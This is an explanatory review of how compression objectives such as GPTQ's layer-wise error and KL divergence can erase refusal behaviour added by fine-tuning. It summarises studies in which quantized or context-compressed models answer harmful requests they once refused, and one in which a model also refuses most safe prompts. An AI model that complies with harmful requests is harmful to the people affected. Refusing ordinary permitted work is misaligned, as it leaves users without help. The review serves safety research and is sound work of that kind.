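# Why compression objectives based on reconstruction error can lose behaviours added by fine-tuning, and what could preserve them

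## How does compression decide which errors to make?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) noted in *GPTQ* that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 fill about 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time. Compression makes a trained model smaller so that it runs on fewer or cheaper machines. The smaller model cannot reproduce the original exactly, so a compression method needs a rule for choosing which differences to accept. Most methods minimise a reconstruction error, which is some measure of how far the compressed model is from the original. Some researchers argue that the usual measures miss behaviours that developers add late in training, such as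 refusing harmful requests.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers usually train a language model in two phases, as *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an internet-scale body of text. The resulting pre-trained, or base, model continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller set of chosen examples until the model follows instructions and answers the way its developer wants.

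*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open family of models, include 2.1 million examples for the model to imitate, followed by 150,000 preference pairs. A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Such pairs can teach a model to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled several answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself and, when these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, used the refusal as the chosen answer.

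Refusal is a convenient example of an added behaviour because benchmarks can measure it before and after fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final instruction-tuned model 3.9%. "Added" is a slight overstatement, though, because pre-trained models already refuse some harmful requests. The online post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that they refused 48%, against 90% for chat models. In two small open models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning reinforced a mechanism that pre-training had already produced. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, did not fit that pattern.

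Subtracting the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight delta:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(pre-trained)

*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the delta as often small but important for behaviour. Its size depends on the amount of training. In *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems changed each weight by an average of about 0.0005 with 100,000 examples and about 0.002 with 14 million. The paper also reports averages between 0.002 and 0.004 in recent, heavily fine-tuned models. Standard compression methods don't use the delta, because they treat the fine-tuned model as the original and leave the pre-trained model out of the calculation.

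### Rounding a weight

Post-training quantization stores a finished model's numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16, without full retraining. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, call it the de facto standard for running language models efficiently. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so every weight has to move to one of 16 points on a grid. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the usual formula. For a weight w and a bit-width b, the stored integer is

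q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

and the value that the model computes with afterwards is

ŵ = s · (q − z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points. The zero-point z is the integer that stands for exactly zero. The clamp moves values outside the grid to the nearest end.

If a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, fifteen steps of 0.05 cover the range, so the scale s is 0.05 and the zero-point z is 6. A weight of 0.137 divided by 0.05 is 2.74, which rounds to 3, and adding the zero-point gives the stored integer 9. Decoding it gives 0.05 × (9 − 6) = 0.15, an error of 0.013. The error for any weight inside the range is at most half a step, here 0.025. A weight of 0.60 would lie outside the grid and come back as 0.45. A wider grid would avoid that clipping error but make the step coarser for every other weight. Many methods therefore give each small group of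 weights its own scale. Using groups of 128 adds about 0.15 bits per weight, according to Frantar and colleagues' figures.

Some quantization schemes also round the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. W4A4, which uses 4 bits for both weights and activations, is very efficient but more likely to lose quality. Models can also be compressed by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines pruning and distillation to shrink a Polish-language model.

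### Three measures of error

Rounding every weight to its nearest grid point minimises the weight MSE, the mean squared error between the old weights and the new ones. For N weights it is

weight MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)².

An error of 0.013 costs the same wherever in the model it falls.

Weights matter only through what they do to inputs, however. A linear layer multiplies its weight matrix W by a matrix X of incoming activations, and the layer-output error compares that product before and after quantization. Wee and colleagues write it as

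‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where Q stands for quantization and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. If the activations stay at full precision, Q(X) is simply X.

KL divergence compares what comes out at the end of the whole model. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If p is the original model's distribution and q the compressed model's, then

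KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

summed over the tokens y. The result is zero when the distributions agree. Suppose that the original gives one token 90% and another 10%. A compressed model that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.037, and one that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.37. Each term carries the factor p(y), so the tokens that the original model considers likely have the most influence on the sum. Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2026), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, state the goal of rounding in these terms: among all the weight settings that the grid allows, find the one with the smallest average KL divergence over a sample of text.

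Weight MSE and layer-output error are local measures, so they ignore the later layers, which may amplify a small difference or cancel it. KL divergence is an end-to-end objective and includes those effects, but it is hard to minimise. There are far too many possible roundings to search. Following the gradient is also difficult, as *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) explains, because it takes repeated passes through the full model and the rounding function is flat between its jumps. *OptRot* approximates the KL divergence by adding up the layer-output errors. Tseng and colleagues think layer-output error is a poor proxy because it ignores later layers, and their own method takes the end-to-end error into account when rounding.

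### How GPTQ weights the errors

GPTQ is the most commonly used method for quantizing weights, according to Gadhikar and colleagues. It minimises the layer-output error, one layer at a time. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, write this objective in a form that makes plain which errors are expensive:

E‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² = tr((W − Ŵ) H (W − Ŵ)ᵀ), with H = E[x xᵀ]

Here Ŵ is the quantized matrix, x is a vector of inputs to the layer, and E is the average over a sample of text called the calibration set. H is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of inputs i and j. The identity holds because a vector of rounding errors e in one row of the matrix changes that row's output by e·x. The average square of that change is e H eᵀ, and the trace (tr) sums these averages over the rows.

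For a row with only two weights, the cost is

e₁² H₁₁ + 2 e₁e₂ H₁₂ + e₂² H₂₂.

The first and last terms count an error more heavily where the input is usually large. The middle term lets errors offset each other when two inputs tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier example, a weight moved from 0.137 to 0.15, so e₁ = 0.013. If H₁₁ = 4, H₂₂ = 1 and H₁₂ = 1.8, and the second weight doesn't change, the sum is 4 × 0.013², or 0.00068. Lowering the second weight by 0.0234 reduces the sum to 0.00013, about a fifth of that. An objective that minimised weight MSE would reject this adjustment, because it moves the weights as a whole further from their original values.

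GPTQ makes adjustments of this kind throughout the matrix. It rounds one column, shifts the remaining full-precision columns to compensate, and moves to the next. When it reaches a new block of layers, it computes H from the activations of the partly quantized model, so the inputs include the errors from earlier blocks. Frantar and colleagues quantized a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one graphics processor.

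That speed depends on H being small. Tseng and colleagues show that, near the original weights, the KL divergence also grows as a quadratic function of the weight errors. The matrix in that function has a row and a column for every weight, so for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights it would have about 280 trillion entries. GPTQ uses H, which has 17 million entries, in its place.

H depends only on the layer's inputs on the calibration text. Each of its eigenvalues is the average squared size of the input along one direction. Chee and colleagues examined H in OPT models (an open family from Meta) with up to 2.7 billion weights. In the vast majority of layers, fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest. A minority of directions therefore carried most of the activity on that text, and an error along one of the others added very little to the loss.

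### Other uses of the inputs

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the weight channels that receive large activations by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This reduces the relative rounding error on those weights. The method searches for the factors that give the lowest layer-output error.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, its size times the norm of the input it multiplies. Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights in each row to zero. The squared norms are the diagonal entries of H, up to a constant.

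Other methods reshape the numbers before any rounding takes place. Their main target is outliers. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few activation features were about 100 times larger than typical ones, and a single extreme value spoils the grid for everything that shares its scale. In the worked example above, one additional weight of 3.0 would stretch the step from 0.05 to 0.22. The remedy rests on an identity that holds for any invertible matrix T:

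WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

At full precision the output stays the same, but WT and T⁻¹X may be much easier to round than W and X. A scaling can move large values out of the activations and into the weights, as in SmoothQuant. A rotation mixes the coordinates, which spreads an extreme value over many of them. QuaRot uses fixed rotations, SpinQuant learns its rotations, and OSTQuant learns both rotations and scalings by minimising the KL divergence between the quantized model and the original. One pipeline can thus contain two objectives. Wee and colleagues, for instance, train the transformation with an end-to-end loss, then use GPTQ, with its layer-wise loss, for the rounding.

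### Calibration text and quality scores

Measuring layer-output error or KL divergence requires running text, called the calibration set, through the model. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) describes the usual calibration set as small, unlabelled and drawn at random from web text. For GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total, from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Sun and colleagues adopted the same sample size for Wanda, and *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) calls it the default in pruning research.

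*Two For The Price Of One* (2026) still recommends 128 calibration sequences as a practical choice, having found only modest gains from 256. *Frequency Matters* (2026) lists C4 and the Pile, a large mixed collection assembled for pre-training, among the general calibration datasets in common use. Wee and colleagues calibrate on 128 samples of WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. All three datasets contain general text like that used in pre-training, rather than conversations between a user and an assistant.

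Researchers then judge the compressed model mainly by perplexity and task accuracy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. OPT-175B scores 8.34 on WikiText-2 at full precision. At 4 bits, Frantar and colleagues got 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with nearest rounding on the same grid, so GPTQ's choice of errors avoided nearly all of the increase in perplexity. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy across seven such tests, and Wee and colleagues across eleven.

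An average like this can stay the same while individual answers change. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with their compressed versions across 1,707 model-task pairs. The share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 of the pairs, accuracy was identical before and after compression, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a threshold set in advance for how large a difference would count as equivalent.

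Frantar and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their tests focused on "leading accuracy" metrics such as perplexity. They called for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, especially bias.

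## In what sense could a reconstruction loss be blind to behaviour?

In a paper first released in November 2025, Wee and colleagues argue that the standard quantization objective is incomplete. Reconstruction error compares the quantized model only with the fine-tuned one, so it measures how far the quantized model has moved but not whether it has moved back towards complying with harmful requests. In their view, the error therefore gives no signal against behavioural regression, a return to what the model did before fine-tuning. They add a term to the loss that pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained one.

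*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, November 2026) applies the same argument to context compression, which shortens a model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. An encoder turns a text into a small number of vectors, and the language model (the decoder) reads those vectors in place of the tokens. Nguyen and Lin argue that training an encoder to preserve meaning does not reward it for preserving the features that trigger a refusal. The decoder could then receive the full meaning of a harmful request and still answer it.

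### A test with compressed requests

Context compression normally applies to a long document, while the user's question stays in ordinary tokens. Nguyen and Lin compressed the entire request, so the decoder had no other information about it. Their two encoders were the In-context Autoencoder (ICAE), which produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder, which produces one vector for every few tokens. For testing, they used harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a held-out half of the 312 harmful prompts they had generated themselves. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

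Refusal rates on harmful requests, in per cent, before and after compression:

| Decoder and encoder | Own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ARC | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, ARC | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |

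Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 5 and 60 percentage points. Nguyen and Lin also used uncompressed prompts to fit a refusal direction at each layer of the two decoders they had paired with ICAE. This is a direction in the model's activations that separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers. Harmful prompts normally scored high along this direction, but after compression their scores turned negative and, in most layers, closely followed those of prompts the model answers.

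The decoders could still refuse. Nguyen and Lin encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a sentence saying that it violated the model's safety guidelines, and averaged the difference between the two encodings. Adding a multiple of that difference to the compressed vectors, mainly where a classifier detected unsafe content, raised Mistral v0.2's refusal rate on HarmBench from 16.5% back to 57.5%. This shows that the damage is reversible, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since adding a cue to refuse would probably raise refusals whatever had lowered them.

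Refusals clearly fell, but it is less certain that they fell because the encoders had learned only to reconstruct, since neither encoder in the refusal experiment was trained on reconstruction alone. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained ICAE to continue texts as well as reproduce them, and then fine-tuned it on instructions. Pilchen, Grave and Perez (2025), in *ARC-Encoder*, alternated reconstruction with continuation. They had found that training on reconstruction alone could give nearly perfect reconstruction of short texts at 16-fold compression and still leave the decoder with vectors it could not use well, because the decoder tended to repeat the whole text instead of picking out what mattered. This supports the general point that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

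Nguyen and Lin did not measure reconstruction on their own harmful prompts either. Ge and colleagues had reported near-perfect recovery of texts up to about 300 tokens, but on general text and before instruction tuning. The decoder may also have refused less often because it received the request in a form that normally carries a document. To make the ARC encoders work with instruction-tuned decoders, Nguyen and Lin trained them further on dolphin-r1, a dataset from Quixi AI, a group that lists "unalignment" among its interests. The dataset might have lowered the refusal rates in the ARC results, but nobody has shown that it did.

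### What "no signal" gets wrong

Reconstruction error gives some information about behaviour, so it is not literally blind to it. A compressed model with exactly the original weights would refuse the same prompts as the original. Smaller errors generally allow less change in any behaviour, and a small KL divergence between the two models' outputs on a harmful prompt limits how much the probability of refusing that prompt can change.

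Every setting that the grid allows has some error, so minimising the loss means choosing among imperfect candidates. Suppose candidate A has a slightly lower loss than candidate B, but B still refuses harmful requests and A does not. Minimising the loss selects A. The loss is therefore blind to behaviour in the sense that, at a fixed bit budget, its ranking does not favour errors that preserve the behaviour.

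This version is harder to refute than the literal one. It can be true even if reconstruction error correlates strongly with lost refusals overall, because going from 3 bits to 8 reduces every kind of error. A fair test therefore has to compare models with the same number of bits.

A bad ranking could have several causes. The calibration text may never trigger the behaviour. The loss may measure error at only one layer. It may average errors on a few decisive tokens with errors on many others, or penalise errors of equal size equally, whatever their effect on the answer. Papers on the subject often treat these as one problem, although they need different fixes.

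### Calibration text that never triggers a refusal

Take a layer with two inputs. One is a common feature with a mean square of 1 on the calibration text. The other is a refusal feature, which is active only when a request is harmful and has a mean square of 0.0001. If the two are uncorrelated, the layer-output error for one row of weights is

e₁² × 1 + e₂² × 0.0001.

An error of 0.01 on the first weight adds 0.0001 to the loss. An error of 0.5 on the second weight is fifty times larger but adds only 0.000025. If rounding must produce one of these errors, minimising the loss means choosing the one that damages the refusal weight.

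A feature that equalled 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest would have a mean square of 0.0001. When a harmful request arrives and the feature equals 1, the damaged weight shifts the layer's output by 0.5. The squared error on that token is 0.25, which is 2,500 times the average squared error that the method avoided.

The same arithmetic suggests that the ranking of the two errors reverses once the feature is active on more than four tokens in 10,000, or about 105 tokens in GPTQ's usual calibration set of 262,000. A few harmful requests would supply that many if the feature stays active throughout each one, but it would take about a hundred if the feature is active on only one token per request.

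Compensation between weights can make the damage worse. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the off-diagonal entry H₁₂ would be 0.005. To minimise the loss after an error of 0.01 on the first weight, the method would then move the refusal weight by 0.5 in the opposite direction, which lowers the total loss from 0.0001 to 0.000075. In practice Frantar and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which would make the shift far smaller. The example still shows that the objective favours putting corrections in weights for rarely used inputs.

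Research on sparse autoencoders provides some indirect evidence that the choice of text matters. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components, so its training also minimises a reconstruction error. The online post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two sparse autoencoders for the same small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both datasets had chat formatting. On conversations, the Pile autoencoder explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat autoencoder explained 81%.

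The gap was much wider for the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile autoencoder to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. The training text even mattered more than the model, since an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations over conversations reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations over the Pile. The experiment covered one small model with one autoencoder per dataset, and it didn't involve compressing weights. Still, a modest difference in overall reconstruction hid a large difference in the part that controls refusals.

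### A loss that stops at the layer

A layer-wise objective measures the error in each layer's output without accounting for how later layers respond to it. If a later layer is very sensitive to small changes along the refusal direction, an error that adds little to the loss can have a large effect on refusals.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Beyond local reconstruction* (2025) describes the conventional target as the original weights' output on inputs already distorted by earlier quantization. A layer could match that target exactly and still pass the distortion on. The paper proposes matching the layer's output in the original model instead. *Any-Rate* (2026) computes H from each layer's inputs in the original model, so errors from earlier layers never affect the calculation for later ones.

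*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) proves that correcting for inherited error can make the final output worse. In a small example, three layers each multiply their input by one weight, and the quantized weights can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The original weights are 1.3, 2 and 0.9, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2.34.

Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value gives 1, 2 and 1, and an output of 2. Suppose we instead choose the second weight to compensate for the first layer's error. The second layer originally output 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, and its input is now 1, so the best allowed weight is 3. The third weight would need to be 0.78 to recover the original output, but the nearest allowed value is still 1, so the final output is 3. This correction reduces the error at the second layer from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the error in the final output from 0.34 to 0.66.

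The theorem is about numerical output and doesn't specifically address refusals. It is relevant to them because a refusal also depends on the model's final output, which can be poor even when each local choice is good.

An end-to-end objective such as KL divergence avoids this problem, but it can still miss behaviours that the calibration text doesn't elicit. If the calibration set consists of Wikipedia articles, a KL divergence of zero shows only that the two models make the same predictions on those articles.

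### A few decisive tokens

Refusals often begin with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The opening strongly influences the rest of the answer. The pre-trained version of the model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when it was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

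Qi and colleagues then compared the aligned and pre-trained models token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, which assumes that a pre-trained model already tends to continue a text in the way it began. Once an answer opens with a refusal, fine-tuning then has little left to change, so the training gradients concentrate on the early tokens.

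Suppose, then, that compression lowers the probability of a refusing first token from 0.9 to 0.4. Treating every other token as a single alternative, the KL divergence at that position is

0.9 log(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.55 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the recorded refusal is 200 tokens long and the models agree on the other 199, the average is 0.0028. The average would be about the same if every one of the 200 tokens had slipped from 90% to 87.6%. The first change turns most refusals into compliance. The second would leave most answers as they were.

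If one calibration text in a thousand is a harmful request, and agreement is perfect on all the other texts, the average falls to 0.0000028. A calibration set of 128 texts drawn at that rate would contain no harmful requests 88% of the time, so the effects of scarcity and averaging are hard to separate in practice.

Agreement on the remaining 199 tokens is a plausible assumption because methods usually compute the divergence along a fixed text. The compressed model predicts the later tokens of the refusal with "I cannot" already in front of them, so it may predict them well even if it would have opened with "Sure" on its own. The calculation leaves out the harmful answer that the model would then have written.

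An averaged loss still includes the damage to the first token, so repairing that token without making any other worse would lower the loss. The behaviour can be lost when a method must trade some tokens off against others, and a tiny improvement on each of many ordinary tokens outweighs the damage to one important token.

Some evidence suggests that weighting all tokens equally is a poor choice even for ordinary text. In *RSQ*, Sung, Yadav and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3 bits using WikiText-2 passages of 4,096 tokens. When they counted the layer-output error on every token, the model's perplexity was 9.51 and its average accuracy on ten tasks was 63.8%. Counting only the first quarter of each passage improved these to 9.27 and 64.5%, while using any other quarter gave worse results than using the full passage. Sung and colleagues suggest that models pay heavy attention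 to initial tokens, so errors there do more harm. For models that process images, *SalQ-VLM* (2025) reports that image tokens are so numerous that they dominate an equally weighted loss. Neither result is about refusals, but both show that a uniform average can give too much weight to the wrong tokens.

Refusals may also be concentrated in a few tokens because of older training methods. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. On safety prompts, the trained model differed strongly from its base model throughout its responses, instead of mainly at the start. Averaging should hide less of the damage to a model like this. On general text, though, the divergence between the two models stayed very low, so calibrating on such text would still exercise little of what the safety training had added.

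### Errors of equal size

The ordinary layer-output error charges the same amount for an error of 0.1 in any output feature. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedQuant*, object that some features affect the model's final loss much more than others. They multiply each output error by the gradient of the final loss with respect to that output before squaring it:

Σ ( (∂ℓ/∂Z) · (Z − Ẑ) )²

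Here Z is a layer output, Ẑ is its quantized version, and ℓ is the final loss on the calibration text. If two features each have an error of 0.1, each adds 0.01 to the usual objective. If the gradients of ℓ with respect to those features are 2 and 0.1, they add 0.04 and 0.0001 to the weighted objective. At about 2 bits per weight, using the weighted objective reduced the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2 from 23.31 to 8.83. In a 4-bit scheme that also quantized activations, it reduced perplexity only from 5.95 to 5.89.

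GuidedQuant also partly addresses the problem of locality, because the gradients bring information from later layers into a layer-wise calculation. But the final loss still measures how well the model predicts calibration text, so a feature that matters only for refusing will have a small gradient if the text contains nothing to refuse. It is unclear whether ordinary objectives damage such features more than other features. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found that neurons associated with safety absorbed more quantization error overall, but it did not establish that this changed behaviour.

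Even when the loss covers the whole model and the prompt is harmful, it can fail to distinguish a model that still refuses from one that often complies. Suppose the original model begins its reply with "I" 90% of the time, "Sorry" 5% and "Sure" 5%, where the first two lead to a refusal and the third to compliance. Compression could shift 50 percentage points from "I" to either "Sorry" or "Sure". The KL divergence from the original is 0.61 nats in both cases, but the model still refuses 95% of the time in the first case and only 45% in the second.

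KL divergence cannot distinguish these two models because it doesn't measure what the tokens mean for the user. This sense of blindness comes closest to what Wee and colleagues mean. A pre-trained model would probably give "Sure" a higher probability than the fine-tuned model does, so comparing the compressed model with both could show whether it had moved toward the pre-trained model or away from it.

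### How to tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts that some repairs will work and that others will disappoint:

| Suspected cause | Should restore refusals | Should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful requests in the calibration text | Adding such requests and keeping the layer-wise loss | Switching to KL divergence on the same text |
| A loss that stops at the layer | Minimising KL divergence at the final output, even on general text | Adding harmful requests under the layer-wise loss |
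| Averaging over too many tokens | Giving more weight to the opening of the reply | Adding a few harmful requests at equal weight |
| The same cost for harmful and harmless errors | Adding a term that separates refusing from complying | Lowering the KL divergence on harmful requests by a modest amount |

These causes can act together, and a single experiment often changes several of them. Replacing Wikipedia with chat data that includes refusals supplies the missing text, but it also increases the share of refusal tokens. If refusals recover, either change could be the reason. A cleaner experiment would keep the calibration text fixed and change only the weight on the first few tokens of each reply.

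The claim about harmful and harmless errors needs a different comparison, between two compressed models with the same number of bits and the same KL divergence on harmful requests, measured at the start of the reply. If one model refuses much more often than the other, the size of the error cannot explain the difference. If refusal rates closely follow that divergence, a reconstruction loss on the right text and tokens may be enough for compression.

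At very low precision, there may also be no setting of the weights on the grid that preserves both refusals and general ability. Changing the objective would then only move the damage from one to the other, and the model would need more bits to keep both.

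## Do compressed models stop refusing while their quality scores hold?

Some compressed models stop refusing harmful requests while their quality scores hold, but many do not. In one audit, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 68 percentage points lower than the original's, while its quality score went up. Other 4-bit models refuse about as often as their originals, and a few refuse more. The results differ partly because researchers have tested different models and rounding errors, and partly because they count refusals differently.

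### Fewer refusals at the same quality

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports the largest losses. Sahil Kadadekar asked whether good quality scores after quantization could justify skipping safety tests. He tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights, each at several precisions, for 51 combinations including six baselines. Eleven combinations use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The other compressed versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines, with labels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K that roughly indicate the number of bits per weight.

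Kadadekar measured quality mainly by comparing answers with reference answers, in meaning (BERTScore) and in wording (ROUGE-L). The safety tests included harmful requests from AdvBench. A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2. Nine met that definition, and a tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed it:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
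|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models are in the table. Two of the other four, both versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. At Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, no model's judged refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

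Rounding is unlikely to have improved Llama 3.2 1B by 8 points, so the rise suggests that similarity to a reference answer is an unreliable measure of quality here. Some of these models may have become worse in ways that perplexity or task accuracy would have shown.

Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores across the versions of each model. All 36 pairs of scores correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. These mixed signs are unsurprising, because each correlation rests on fewer than ten versions of a model, and the correlations between two unrelated scores would differ in sign across six models 97% of the time. The result shows that no quality score tracked safety in every model, but the individual cases in the table are stronger evidence against relying on a quality score to judge safety.

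### How firm are those refusal counts?

Gemma 3 12B, a language model, labelled the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of all labels and 91.1% of refusal labels. According to Kadadekar, none of the ten combinations changed category under the second judge. No human checked the labels.

How refusals were counted mattered more than which judge was used. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, matching stock refusal phrases gave a refusal rate 65 points away from the judge's. Some judged losses were also smaller than those in the table. No Q3_K_S model's judged refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S row would not have reached the 10-point threshold if refusals had been judged.

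Models that refused less also refused in less uniform ways. They lost their usual opening phrases, used more varied ones, and wrote longer refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that a refusal depends heavily on its first few tokens. Kadadekar combined four such signs into a Refusal Template Stability Index:

RTSI = Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in sign i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weight wᵢ is proportional to the strength of its correlation with lost refusals. The four signs are the share of answers with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings, and the average length of a refusal.

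A threshold of 0.10 flagged all ten combinations in the table and left 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the signs and the threshold using the same 45 versions. Refitting the weights with one version left out at a time gave the same result, but this tests only the weights, not the signs or the threshold. The share of distinct openings alone flagged nine of the ten. The index also needs a sample of the compressed model's refusals, and measuring the refusal rate directly probably takes little extra work once that sample has been collected.

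Examining the models' internals was less useful for identifying dangerous versions. Kadadekar applied four probes to 17 versions, 11 of them quantized. Changes in first-token uncertainty and in the models' confidence did not identify the dangerous versions. The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized model, so it had barely turned even where refusals had collapsed. Rounding error was 1.39 times as large in neurons associated with safety as in other neurons, but this gap appeared in both safe and dangerous versions. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

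### Lost refusals with the weights untouched

Refusals can also disappear when the weights stay at full precision. While a language model writes, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The model reads this key-value cache to produce each new token, and the cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only the cache. They tested eleven instruction-tuned models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure was the share of originally refused requests that a model answered after compression.

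With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B answered 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Someone checking only perplexity would have missed the change in Mistral's refusals and worried about Llama's with little reason. The check would have worked for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose refusals collapsed at 6 bits while its perplexity rose 1,803-fold.

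This measure doesn't count requests that a model starts refusing after compression, so random changes would look like a loss of refusals even if they added as many as they removed. Such changes probably explain little of Mistral's 15.2% loss, since Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals, also at 4 bits.

Some models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, but answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. This differs from drifting back towards a compliant pre-trained model, which would refuse fewer prompts of both kinds.

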